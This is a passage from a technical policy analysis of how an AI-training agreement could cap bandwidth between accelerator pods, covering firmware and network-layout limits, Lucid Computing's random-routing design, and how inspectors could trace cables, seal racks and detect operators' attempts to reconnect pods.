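Requiring several signatures would reduce the power of any single key holder. Petrie and colleagues suggest operating licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. The chip's permanent start-up program would have to enforce this requirement. If only the replaceable firmware enforced it, the manufacturer could sign a new version without it. Ansari classes shared cryptographic control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one signatory stops responding.

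If two rival governments must both sign a change, neither could loosen the limit alone, but each could block the other's repairs and security updates. Letting either side tighten the limit alone would be worse, because one government could then cripple the other's AI services during a crisis. Ansari considers this kind of remote authority politically unacceptable to many states, even if the technology works. The parties could reduce the problem by letting inspectors in each data centre approve replacement chips and requiring both signatures only for new firmware and new caps.

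An expiry date creates a similar dilemma. If the limit disappears when the parties fail to renew it, an operator can escape it by waiting. If the chips slow down instead, whoever refuses to sign gains leverage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements built on fixed rules from enforcement at someone's discretion. For an interconnect limit, fixed rules seem safer. The firmware could contain a schedule of caps agreed in advance, and any departure from it would need both signatures.

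Manufacturers may want a limit to be easy to lift. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of US export controls, argues that companies could respond to a limit on link speed by selling chips with "configurable" speeds that can be changed after sale. A company that expects an agreement to be temporary would have an incentive to do the same, since a chip that customers can later unlock is worth more than one with a permanent limit.

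### What a changeable limit offers

The strongest argument for a firmware limit is that it can be added to chips already in use. CNAS suggested in 2024 that firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported AI chips. An update could similarly slow a chip's outside links, if the chip's design lets firmware control them. This could cover many of the older chips that a fused limit would leave unrestricted for years.

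Old firmware is the main obstacle. One unlocked driver was enough to defeat the RTX 3060's limiter. An H100 has no interconnect limit today, so every official firmware version released for it is unlocked and has a valid signature. The update that adds the limit would also have to raise the minimum version number above all of these on every chip, and inspectors would have to confirm this. Chips whose version check doesn't cover the relevant part of the firmware could not hold the limit securely. The operator might also claim that some chips had failed or been scrapped before the update, and keep them unlocked elsewhere.

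CNAS's proposed security module would help with bugs found later by stopping a chip from working unless its firmware was current. An operator could not avoid a fix by refusing to install it. However, the operator would depend on whoever issues the updates, which raises the dispute over keys again.

Firmware also suits a cap that needs regular review. The parties could lower or raise it in one coordinated update, or remove it when the agreement ended, without scrapping any hardware.

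These advantages are greatest where the operator cannot sign firmware and the inspector trusts whoever can. American inspectors checking NVIDIA chips in China would be in roughly that position, although Chinese engineers could still look for flaws. Where the operator's government controls the manufacturer, a firmware limit mainly prevents accidents and violations by individual companies. The inspector would need another barrier that a signed update cannot remove, such as missing cables.

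## How secure is a limit held by the network's layout?

An operator can undo a topology limit in seconds if it exists only in software settings, and in hours or days if technicians have to install cables and switches. Its security therefore depends mostly on who controls the equipment at the edge of each pod. The strongest version possible with existing products has no backend network and routes all remaining traffic through a limiter that the inspector controls.

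The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for an operator that already has the staff and equipment.

| Limit | Who could undo it | Time | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical segmentation | The operator's network administrators | Seconds | A log entry on the operator's own equipment |
| Reduced port speeds | The same administrators | Seconds | A log entry and a brief break in the connection |
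| Traffic shaping on the operator's switches | The same administrators | Seconds | A log entry and higher traffic counts |
| Limiter under the inspector's control | A technician who runs a cable around it, or a hacker | Minutes by cable, perhaps months by hacking | A moved cable or broken seal, but perhaps nothing after a hack |
| Backend network removed | Technicians with switches and cables | Hours to days | New equipment in plain view |

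### Settings on the operator's own equipment

Logical segmentation divides one physical network into several virtual ones. On Ethernet, a switch marks each packet with a group number and delivers it only to ports in that group. On InfiniBand, a fast network common in training clusters, management software gives each port a list of groups it may communicate with. An operator could put each pod in its own group.

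But segmentation controls which machines may communicate, not how much they may send. A storage server that belongs to two groups can pass any amount of data between them. The groups are also easy to change. A June 2026 notice in NVIDIA's *Networking / Communications* advertises "one-click" security profiles for separating the customers on an InfiniBand network, and an administrator could presumably remove the separation about as easily.

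Lowering a port's speed limits how much data it can carry, but only in large steps. NVIDIA lists its BlueField-3 network card at 425 Gb/s when a port uses four lanes and 212.5 Gb/s when it uses two. The lower speed is still about 27 GB/s, more than 200 times Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s. Older Ethernet standards come much closer to the proposed caps. A 1 Gb/s port matches Lucid's cap exactly, and a 100 Mb/s port carries 12.5 MB/s. Fast data-centre switches rarely run that slowly, so the operator would have to put an older switch in the path. That would be more secure than a speed setting, because no command can make the older switch's circuits faster.

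Both ends of a link have to use the same speed, so changing the speed interrupts the connection. An inspector who controlled the equipment at one end would notice the interruption.

Traffic shaping can hold a link to almost any figure. The switch gives the link an allowance that refills at a steady rate, and delays packets when the allowance runs out. Over any period of t seconds:

data sent ≤ burst allowance + cap × t

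The burst allowance can matter as much as the cap. Lucid Computing suggests averaging traffic over a minute or an hour, and uses 60 seconds in its calculations. At 125 MB/s, a one-minute average lets a pod send 7.5 GB in a single burst, and a one-hour average 450 GB. Low-communication training of a trillion-weight model produces a 27 GB update about every five minutes, or 324 GB an hour. That is within the 450 GB allowance, so with the hourly average each update could leave at once instead of taking nearly four minutes, and the cap would not slow the training.

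Administrators can lift a shaping cap, which limits how fast a port transmits, without interrupting the link. NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField cards gives commands for creating, changing and deleting these caps. An operator could run a script that removed the caps every night and restored them before inspectors arrived. The traffic counters would record the extra data, but the operator also controls the counters.

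Such settings are still useful for a company that wants to make a voluntary promise. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no spending on hardware.

### Limiters that the inspector controls

A separate limiter can apply the same kind of cap on a device that the operator's administrators cannot log in to. Lucid would put one on the link that leaves each pod.

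Lucid also suggests that two rivals could each build a limiter and connect the two in series. The link would run at the lower of the two caps, and neither side could raise it alone. This avoids much of the dispute over keys that arises with firmware limits, because each side makes its own device and signs its own firmware. However, either side, or a fault in either device, could cut off the pod. If a limiter let all traffic through when it failed, the operator would have a reason to make it fail.

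Another option is to put a limiter in every server tray. It could run on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores and memory. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at the tray level. They see its success as further evidence that interconnect limits are workable.

Some racks already have cards that an operator could reprogram to cap frontend bandwidth. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes one such rack, Helios, which has a DPU called Salina on the frontend and separate 800 Gb/s adapters on the backend.

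A data processing unit (DPU) can count bytes easily. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a harder task, using a BlueField-3 DPU to compute a fingerprint of every packet. The card's 16 cores could not keep up with a 400 Gb/s link, and its encryption hardware reached only 162 Gb/s because the data had to cross the card's memory twice. A link capped at 1 Gb/s carries less than a hundredth of 162 Gb/s, so one card could probably both enforce the cap and fingerprint the traffic.

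Dividing a pod's cap among its trays is more awkward. A GB200 rack has 18 trays, so a cap of 10 MB/s gives each tray 0.56 MB/s, and a busy tray would reach its limit while others had spare capacity. If every tray could send 10 MB/s, the rack could send 180 MB/s. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have 25,000 trays to manage, and NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* warns that running DPUs at scale can quickly become complex and error-prone without good management software. A single limiter on the pod's outgoing link avoids both problems.

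The operator also owns the server that holds the card. AMD offers a mode in which the Salina DPU takes only power from the server and needs no driver there, and administrators manage the card over the network. Software on the server then has no direct way to reconfigure the limiter. But the traffic has to reach the card by cable, and a technician could plug that cable into the switch instead to bypass the limiter. This bypass doesn't work if the DPU is the server's only network adapter, but the card is then more exposed to attacks from the server's software.

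AMD also describes a box of several DPUs that serves a whole group of servers. It costs less than a card in every server and suits networks where speed matters less, such as a capped pod's. The inspector could lock one such box at the pod's boundary. All of the pod's outgoing cables would have to lead to the box, because if a switch redirected traffic to it instead, one command could turn that redirection off.

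### Removing the backend network

No command can reconnect a cable that has been removed. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, proposes physically removing the backend network from data centres. Racks would keep their internal links and frontend connections, and developers would have to keep each KV cache inside its rack. Operators could also keep islands of a few connected racks, with no backend links between islands. Each island would then count as one pod and have more chips available for training than a single rack.

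In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer judges that governments could securely limit the connections between racks with a year's preparation. Clymer suggests replacing the fast cables with copper connections that run at internet speeds, such as 100 MB/s, and judges that governments could also install limiters set to 100 kB/s within that year.

Older clusters would need more rewiring to separate their pods. Signal65's *Dell AMD Instinct Series GPU Cluster with Dell Networking* (2025) describes servers with eight GPUs each on a "rail-optimised" network. The first GPU of every server connects to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on, so each switch joins many servers directly. A pod of 128 GPUs would span 16 servers, and removing the upper layer of switches would not separate the pod from its neighbours.

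The operator would have to rewire the cluster so that each pod had its own switches. One switch of the type in Dell's design can carry 128 connections of 400 Gb/s. It could connect a whole pod, leaving no capacity for a full-speed link to another pod.

Removing the backend is not enough, because the frontend can carry gradients too. An assessment of Plan A's verification measures raised this objection and estimated that the frontend carries about a quarter as much per rack, 1 TB/s against 4 TB/s. Both figures came from ChatGPT. Manufacturers' specifications give a wider range:

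| Hardware | Backend, each way | Frontend, each way | Frontend as a share of backend | Time to send DeepSeek-R1's gradient over the frontend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | One-half | 0.7 seconds |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | 7.2 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | One-eighth | 1.5 seconds |
| 16 Dell servers, 128 GPUs | 6.4 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | One-quarter | 0.8 seconds |

The Dell row assumes that eight of each server's ten 400 Gb/s adapters serve the backend, one per GPU, and the other two serve the frontend. A quarter is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but too low for the GB200 and too high for the GB300.

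The objection applies to all three. If a training step takes ten seconds, sending the gradient over the frontend adds at most 15 per cent to that time, and less if the chips keep computing during the transfer. These figures are based on port speeds, and the switches above the racks may carry less than all the ports combined. But an operator who had just dismantled a backend network would have plenty of spare switches to strengthen the frontend. An agreement would need to cap the frontend's bandwidth and require the old switches to be removed from the site.

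How long it takes to rebuild a backend depends on how much of it the operator wants. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 1,400 GB200 racks and at least 100,000 backend cables. At two minutes per cable, 100 technicians would need about 33 hours to reconnect them.

A cheating operator could manage with far less, because one 400 Gb/s cable per rack is enough for low-communication training. Cisco describes a switch with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s. Two layers of these switches, 66 in total, could connect all 1,400 racks with about 2,800 cables. Twenty technicians could plug in the cables in under five hours, but the switches would fill more than three racks and be hard to hide.

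Bypassing the limiters would be even easier, because the frontend's switches are already in place and the operator would need only one extra cable per rack, or 1,400 in all. This makes the limiters and the cables around them the weakest part of the arrangement once the backend is gone, so inspectors should give them the most attention.

### Random routing as a second obstacle

Lucid's August 2026 design adds a second obstacle by making it hard for one pod to send data to any particular other pod. The parties group the machines into pods just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. In Lucid's example, a GB200 rack serves a model with 6 trillion weights. Each pod may send and receive up to 1 Gb/s. Pods cannot contact each other directly. All requests go through routers that both sides have approved, and each router picks a pod at random from a group of at least 100.

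Random routing makes it harder to train models too large for one pod. A model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the permitted size, would need 480 TB for its training state at 8 bytes per weight. A pod has only 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the operator would have to split the model's layers into 16 stages, each in a different pod.

A pod that finishes its stage must pass its intermediate results to a pod that holds the next stage. It can send them to a program outside the pods, much as it would send an answer to a user. But when that program sends the results back in, the router chooses which pod receives them. Only about one pod in 16 holds the right stage, and the others cannot use the data.

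Lucid's formula for the slowdown factor is:

I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Slowdown factor | To be calculated |
| τ₀ | Tokens per second that each pod would process without the limits | 12,000 |
| S | Number of stages | 16 |
| b | Bytes passed from one stage to the next for each token, after any compression | 32,768 |
| f | Share of pods that hold the stage a message needs | 1/16 |
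| β | Cap on data entering a pod, in bytes per second | 125,000,000 |

Each token passes between stages 15 times in the forward pass and 15 times in the backward pass, which takes about 1 MB of data. Because only one delivery in 16 reaches a useful pod, the pods have to receive about 16 MB for every token. At 125 MB/s, that allows roughly 8 tokens per second per pod, compared with 12,000 without the limits:

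12,000 × 30 × 32,768 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 1,500

Lucid then assumes that the operator can compress the intermediate results fourfold, which reduces the slowdown to about 370. It gives a lower bound of 350 and central estimates between 1,000 and 10,000.

Lucid gives the example of a training run on 40 trillion tokens, which 440 unrestricted pods would finish in three months. With a 370-fold slowdown, the same run would take 10,000 pods (720,000 GPUs) about four years. Two further advances, eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model, would together reduce the slowdown to about 140-fold and the time to a year and a half.

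Anthropic's Claude generated this analysis. When Lucid published it, nobody had built the design or tested it against adversaries, though Lucid's engineers were working on a version to test on a partner's cluster. The analysis also contains at least one error. It leaves out as negligible the traffic needed to average updates between copies of the model, but that traffic is about 2 MB per token, while the traffic in the formula is only 1 MB per token. Including it would make training slower, so the error doesn't weaken the bound.

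### Where the bound breaks down

The bound depends on who decides which pods share a router. If the operator decides, it could put 100 pods behind one router and load the same stage into all of them. Every message through that router would then reach a useful pod, so f would rise from 1/16 to 1. With fourfold compression, the slowdown would fall to about 25, and the 10,000 pods would finish the run in about 100 days instead of four years.

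As a remedy, Lucid proposes that the inspector assign pods to routers at random and repeat the draw periodically. After each draw, the operator would have to reload the pods to make the groups uniform again. Lucid calculates that reloading would take 30 to 70 hours under the cap, and considers even a weekly draw a heavy burden.

A weekly draw looks too rare. If reloading took 70 hours, the operator would still have 98 hours a week for training:

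25 × 168 ÷ 98 ≈ 43

The slowdown would rise only from 25 to 43, far short of 350. A draw every three days would leave almost no time for training, unless the operator could avoid moving the optimizer values, which make up much of the data. The parties might do better to let every router send requests to any pod in the building, leaving no groups to arrange.

Load balancing could create another way around the limit. Random routing will sometimes send too many requests to one pod, so Lucid suggests letting a busy pod ask for a pause of, for example, ten seconds. But if all the pods with the wrong stage asked for a pause together, the next message would go to the pod with the right one. To prevent this, Lucid says the routers would have to limit how many pods can pause at once.

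The protection also shrinks for smaller models. Suppose the operator trains a model with 12 trillion weights, only twice the permitted size, that needs a fifth of the computation per token but passes on equally large intermediate results. Lucid's formula then gives a slowdown of about 300-fold, or 75-fold with 4-fold compression.

Random routing makes little difference if the whole training state fits in one pod, because every pod can use every update. Lucid's analysis excludes such models from its bound but assumes that the cap and the router would still stop an operator from training them efficiently on many pods. That assumption seems too optimistic for a model with a trillion weights, because low-communication training would need only about 91 MB/s per pod, which is below the cap. A server outside the pods would have to combine the updates, but Lucid's analysis already assumes the operator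 has unlimited computing there.

Lucid presents the design as a first phase, to be followed by network taps and recomputation of sampled outputs. The design gives weaker guarantees than these later methods, but the inspector doesn't need access to model weights or users' data, or GPUs to recompute outputs.

### What developers would have to change

Under Lucid's design, a pod may only receive requests and return answers. Many AI agents also search the web, run code and open files. A model in a pod could still output a web search query, but a program outside the pod would have to run the search and send the result back through the router as a new request.

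Lucid expects this to require only modest changes for text generation, classification and similar services, especially where developers already use standard serving software. It would be much more disruptive for researchers who debug programs inside the pod, install software as needed or connect directly to databases, because they would have to move that work to other machines.

Losing stored conversations could add a larger overhead. Serving systems normally send a user's next message to the pod that holds the conversation's KV cache. With random routing among 100 pods, the message has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching that pod, so the new pod usually has to process the whole conversation again.

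Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of text and makes 50 tool calls, each adding 2,000 tokens. The pods process 110,000 input tokens in total if they store the cache, and about 3 million, or 28 times as many, if they don't. Moving the cache between pods would not help much, since even Moonshot's compact cache takes longer to send over a 1 Gb/s link than to recompute.

Lucid's cap allows for the extra traffic from resending conversations, but its analysis does not estimate how much extra computation this requires. Lucid acknowledges that random routing is likely to reduce performance and calls for more research. For services that mostly run long agent tasks, the extra computation could decide whether developers accept the design. An agreement that used a cap without random routing would avoid that computation.

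### Chips already installed

A topology limit is the only kind an operator can apply to every accelerator already in use. Fused limits require new chips, and some older chips could not hold a firmware limit securely. Cables, switches and limiters are outside the chip, so the same method works for NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei hardware of any age.

A country that left the agreement could restore its clusters within days if it had kept the old switches and cables. Requiring countries to send this equipment abroad would give the other parties more warning.

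A topology limit could also be used until more secure chips are available. Clymer suggests that after about two years of work on verification, governments might be able to add more robust security features to the chips themselves. Operators could then keep the limiters in place while they replaced their older accelerators.

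## How could inspectors check cables, optics and switches?

Inspectors can map a data centre's wiring by counting ports and tracing a random sample of cables, using tools that network technicians already own. In a building with 20,000 cables, checking about 2,800 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20 altered ones. The main weakness is timing, because at two minutes per cable, one technician could put all 20 back in their declared places in 40 minutes, before inspectors check them.

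Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable today, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Most other methods are less ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Cable inspection would also fill a gap in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-GPU prototype, which relies on the operator to attest that the monitor covers every link between machines. Inspectors could test that claim by looking for unmonitored links.

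### The operator's declaration

Suppose a site has 555 GB200 racks, with about 40,000 accelerators, and each rack is one pod. The operator has disconnected the backend network. All the frontend and management cables in a rack should lead to that rack's own switches, and a single cable should run from there through a limiter to the rest of the building. The port counts for one rack give these totals:

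| Item | Per rack | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend cables | 36 | about 20,000 |
| Management cables | 18 | about 10,000 |
| Backend ports, which should be empty | 72 | about 40,000 |
| Limiters | 1 | 555 |

Before the visit, the operator gives the inspectors a plan that lists both ends of every cable and its length. The plan also gives the serial numbers of the switches, adapters, cables and optical transceivers, which are plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light. The operator has to submit the plan before learning which cables the inspectors will check, so that it cannot adjust the plan to fit the sample.

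Serial numbers let inspectors compare the plan with suppliers' delivery records. If a manufacturer delivered 620 switches and the plan lists 555, the operator has to account for the other 65. Baker and colleagues include supplier information and financial audits among their supplementary checks for hidden clusters. Supplier records are less useful if the operator's government controls the supplier. A serial number alone is weak evidence, because anyone can copy a label, and an operator could show the same switch twice by moving it between halls. Inspectors can prevent this double counting by attaching their own numbered seal to each switch as they count it.

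Nuclear inspectors also work from a declared design. A plant's operator describes its layout and equipment, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit to confirm that the plant matches the description. They can start during construction, while pipes are still visible, and return after later changes. The declared design also helps them decide where to put seals and cameras. In a new data centre, inspectors could similarly check cable routes before the builders close the floors and ceilings. In an existing building, they would have to open some of those spaces.

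### Counting ports and tracing cables

When the inspectors arrive, the operator's staff must stop touching the network. Otherwise they could correct altered cables in one hall while the inspectors worked in another. The two sides then choose which racks to check by a method that neither controls. For example, each could contribute a secret number, and the sum would determine the racks. Inspectors should reveal the selected racks a few at a time, in case someone who stayed behind in a hall tries to fix the cables first.

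Inspectors begin by counting ports and cables. All the backend ports should be empty, and every cable that leaves a rack should be on the plan. Cankaya notes that data centres use copper for fast connections of up to about 3 to 5 metres and need optical fibre beyond that. Inspectors should therefore look closely at any fibre that leaves a rack and any copper cable between neighbouring racks.

To trace a fibre, a technician unplugs both ends and an inspector shines a light into one. A second inspector confirms that the light comes out at the declared port. This method doesn't rely on the labels. Each GB200 tray has two frontend ports, so if the operator has set it up to do so, a tray can keep serving through one port while inspectors test the other.

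An operator could pass the light test by hiding an optical splitter in the cable. The splitter would send some of the light to the declared switch and the rest to a hidden receiver. Inspectors can look for a splitter with a reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the echoes. The echoes show the fibre's length and any joints or unusual losses along it. If a cable declared as 20 metres long measures 90 metres, it probably goes somewhere else before reaching the switch.

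Inspectors also need to open some server trays to look for undeclared network cards. If the operator had hidden cards in 20 of the example site's nearly 10,000 trays, inspectors would have to open about 1,400 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a hidden card is useless for training across pods unless data can leave the rack, and the cable count would reveal any added cable. Inspectors could therefore open far fewer trays and look mainly for wireless parts.

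Scher and Thiergart warn that a 500 Mb/s radio link, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. At that speed, low-communication training of a trillion-weight model would take only about 1.5 times as long as with fast links. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cankaya proposes that the inspector install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals or sound. To protect the operator's secrets, these sensors would send the inspector only an alarm.

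### Evidence that comes from the operator's equipment

Inspectors can collect much more information by querying the switches. The settings list which ports are active, how fast they run and which groups they belong to. The forwarding table lists the port that leads to each machine's address. Inspectors would need an explanation for any unknown address, or for any setting that copies all traffic from one port to another.

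Switches and servers can exchange neighbour-discovery messages, in which each device sends its name and port number to the device at the other end of the cable. Software can combine these messages into a map of the whole network within minutes. Each transceiver has a small memory chip that stores its manufacturer, type and serial number, which the switch can read.

All of this information comes from equipment that the operator controls. An administrator can rename a switch. Dealers routinely rewrite the identity data in transceivers so that one company's switches will accept another company's modules. Switches normally remove a machine from their forwarding tables when it has sent no traffic for a while, so an operator could disconnect an undeclared machine, wait a few minutes and show inspectors a table that doesn't list it. Altered firmware could return false data in response to any of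 these queries.

| Evidence | Who could falsify it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a cable | Anyone with a label printer | Finding the cable |
| Neighbour-discovery message | A network administrator | Mapping the site quickly and catching mistakes |
| Transceiver identity data | A technician with a cheap programming device | Comparing parts with delivery records |
| Switch settings and forwarding table | An administrator, or someone who alters the firmware | Finding unexpected machines and connections |
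| Empty port | Nobody, while the inspector is looking at it | Showing that no cable is connected there at that moment |
| Traced fibre | Someone who hides a splitter or switch along the route | Showing where the cable leads that day |

Electronic records are still worth collecting because inspectors can catch a false record that disagrees with the others. If a switch's records show that port 12 leads to rack 40, the records from the equipment in rack 40 should show the same connection, and tracing the fibre should confirm it. A mismatch is good evidence of a mistake or a violation, but matching records are weaker evidence of compliance because an operator could falsify them all with one program.

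The network's design determines how much inspectors have to rely on switch settings. If two pods share a switch without limiters in between, only the switch's settings keep them apart. If each pod has its own switches, inspectors can confirm the separation by tracing cables, and changing the settings can't connect the pods. Pods can safely share a switch that they reach only through their limiters, because the limiters cap the traffic between them.

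Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment with a physical switch that limits bandwidth to about 1 Mb/s or allows the normal 400 Gb/s, so that an inspector or a camera can see which setting is in use. Inspectors would also need to test the bandwidth, because the switch's position does not prove that the limit works.

### Wiring that software can change

The fast links inside a rack are too dense to trace by hand. A GB200 rack has 1,296 NVLink connections, which run through a backplane, a block of copper cables at the back of the rack. Inspectors don't need to trace these links, because the agreement allows full speed inside a pod. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer also considers the backplane an impractical place for a limit. But some rack designs can carry NVLink to a neighbouring rack, so inspectors have to check that no such cables leave the pod.

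Optical circuit switches are harder to check because an operator could use them to join pods after inspectors have left, without anyone touching a cable. *TPU v4* (2023) describes the switches that Google uses to connect racks of 64 chips. Tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre into another, and they can change the connections within milliseconds, which lets Google route around failed machines. Google's system also sends light both ways along a single fibre, which halves the number of ports and cables. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a two-way link needs a pair of fibres.

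Such equipment has been on the market for years. *TopoOpt* (2022) lists an optical circuit switch with 384 two-way ports that costs $200,000 and changes its connections in about 10 milliseconds. It also describes a software-controlled patch panel with 1,008 ports that costs about $100,000 and takes several minutes to change its connections. The optical switch could connect 384 of the example site's 555 racks in pairs and, by changing the pairs repeatedly, let each of those racks exchange data with every other in turn.

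An inspector who traces a fibre to one of these devices learns very little about which pods can communicate. The safest rule would be to treat all pods connected to such a device as a single pod unless there is a limiter between each pod and the device. The same rule would apply to ordinary switches.

Inspectors might detect a hidden optical circuit switch by measuring the light at both ends of a fibre. The switches in *TopoOpt* lose 1.5 to 2.7 decibels, or about 30 to 45 per cent of the light. The patch panel in that paper loses less than 0.5 decibels, or 11 per cent, and a slightly dirty connector could cause the same loss. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the cable along its whole route to find a patch panel.

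### How many cables must inspectors check?

Suppose a site has N cables, the operator has altered K of them, and the inspectors check n at random. The chance that they miss all the altered ones is approximately:

(1 − n/N)^K

For 20 altered cables among 20,000, checking 2,800 gives:

(1 − 2,800/20,000)^20 = 0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

A few cables can defeat the limit. A single 400 Gb/s cable carries 50 GB/s, which is 400 times Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s and 5,000 times a 10 MB/s cap. But one altered cable lets only one rack exceed the limit, and that rack gains little unless it can exchange data with others that are also training, so a useful covert cluster needs at least one altered cable per rack.

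The table shows how long such a cluster would take to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. It assumes the speed of the Covenant-72B participants and no delay from communication.

| Racks joined, with one altered cable each | Accelerators | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Cables to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 5 months | 15,500 |
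| 20 | 1,440 | 15 days | 2,800 |
| 100 | 7,200 | 3 days | 590 |
| 555 | 40,000 | 13 hours | 110 |

Larger covert clusters are easier to find. Inspectors would have to check most of the site to detect two joined racks, but a single rack could pass the threshold in ten months without any violation, and joining two would only cut that to five. Twenty joined racks are more worrying because they could pass it in about two weeks.

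These figures apply only if inspectors recognise every altered cable they check. If they recognised only four out of five, they would need to check about 3,500 cables instead of 2,800.

They also assume that the operator has moved cables that are on the plan. If it has added new ones, inspectors who choose from the plan will never select them. Inspectors would do better to choose racks at random and examine every cable in each. If 20 of 555 racks have been altered, fully checking 76 racks gives the same 95 per cent chance of detection. Those 76 racks have about 2,700 frontend cables, so the work is similar, but inspectors can also find undeclared cables.

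The time this takes depends on how quickly inspectors can trace a cable. If two people need ten minutes for each one and spend six hours a day tracing, 2,800 cables take:

2,800 × 10 minutes ÷ 6 hours a day ≈ 78 days for one pair, or 156 inspector-days

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and a trial in a real data centre would give a much better one. Opening servers and reading switch settings would add to the total.

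Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years to verify a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. A team of that size could trace the 2,800 cables in just over five days. If it covered ten such sites, it could visit each about every two and a half months. The IAEA inspects each facility less often, carrying out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or between two and three per facility.

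Andersson Sundén and colleagues also worry about recruitment. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Recruitment should be easier for cable inspections, because most of the work needs network technicians rather than AI researchers.

Future hardware might reduce the need for tracing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that FlexHEG processors could prove they belong to small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. They could also show that all the devices bought for a data centre are still connected there, which would help detect chips the operator had moved to a secret site.

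### Spare parts

Data centres need spare cables. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026), a paper on diagnosing network faults, describes the cable between a server and its nearest switch as the most common point of failure. If 2 per cent of the example site's frontend cables failed each year, technicians would replace 400, or more than one a day.

Limiting the number of spares would achieve little, because almost any practical stock would be large enough for a violation. An operator could join 20 racks with 20 spare cables and one spare switch. Inspectors could instead keep the spares in a sealed store and release each one in exchange for the broken part, which they would then examine. Spare switches are bulkier and probably needed less often, so the operator might hold them at another site.

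If the store also held accelerators, it would have to be inside the monitored area. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and a few spare GB200 trays would exceed that limit.

Frequent repairs also mean the plan will never match the building perfectly. A cable in the wrong port of its own pod's switch doesn't affect the limit, but one that leads to another pod should prompt an immediate investigation.

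### Seals, cameras and locked cabinets

An operator could connect 20 racks the day after a monthly inspection, exceed 10^24 operations in about two weeks and remove the cables before the next visit. Seals and cameras make this harder by preserving evidence between visits.

A good seal has a random pattern that is hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern when fitting the seal and compares it with the photograph on the next visit. Sealing 40,000 empty backend ports one by one would take far too long, but one seal on a rack's door could protect all 72 ports inside.

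Cankaya considers seals a useful addition to constant guarding, but doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that they can detect tampering by a highly capable state. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests verifiable controls on who enters the building and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

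Locked cabinets could greatly reduce the inspectors' work. Suppose each rack is sealed in a cabinet with its switches and limiter, and only one data cable comes out. After checking the inside once, inspectors could check 555 outgoing cables instead of 30,000 frontend and management cables. At ten minutes each, they could trace all 555 in about 31 inspector-days instead of relying on a sample.

Technicians would have to open a sealed cabinet almost every day to replace a failed cable. An inspector could attend each repair, or a camera could record it and the technician could fit a new numbered seal afterwards. The inspectors would then add the repaired racks to their next sample. Cameras could point at the cabinet doors and cable routes, where they would reveal little about the operator's work.

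Scher and Thiergart estimate that a system of physical inspections and cameras would take one to two years to develop. Seals and cameras would alert the other parties if a country left the agreement and reconnected its pods, but they would not stop it from doing so.

### Access without espionage

Foreign inspectors inside a data centre could learn how many chips it holds, which models they are and how the operator arranges and cools them. They might also plant a listening device. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that the openness needed to show compliance appears to make a state less secure. They regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

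Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification always requires trust, because the parties have to trust the declarations and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. This objection also applies to cable inspections, but Friedman thinks "managed access to declared civilian clusters" could be worthwhile.

Managed access is an arms-control practice that lets the host protect its secrets while inspectors answer an agreed question. The operator could turn off screens, cover labels, escort the inspectors and choose their route. But it would not be allowed to cover anything that a pod's data cables lead to, because the cover might hide a switch. To keep a machine out of sight, the operator would first have to disconnect it from the pods and let inspectors confirm the disconnection.

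The inspectors' tools need similar checks. The operator may fear that a cable tester contains a transmitter, while the inspectors may not trust a tester that the operator supplies. The inspectors could bring several identical testers and let the operator choose some at random to take apart. The inspectors would use the rest, then leave them behind.

Switch settings can reveal weaknesses in the operator's computer security. To limit what inspectors see, both sides could agree on a program that runs on a computer in the building, compares the settings with the declared plan and shows only the differences. Cankaya also suggests that the operator could require each inspection team to include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which would make it harder for one government to use the whole team for spying.

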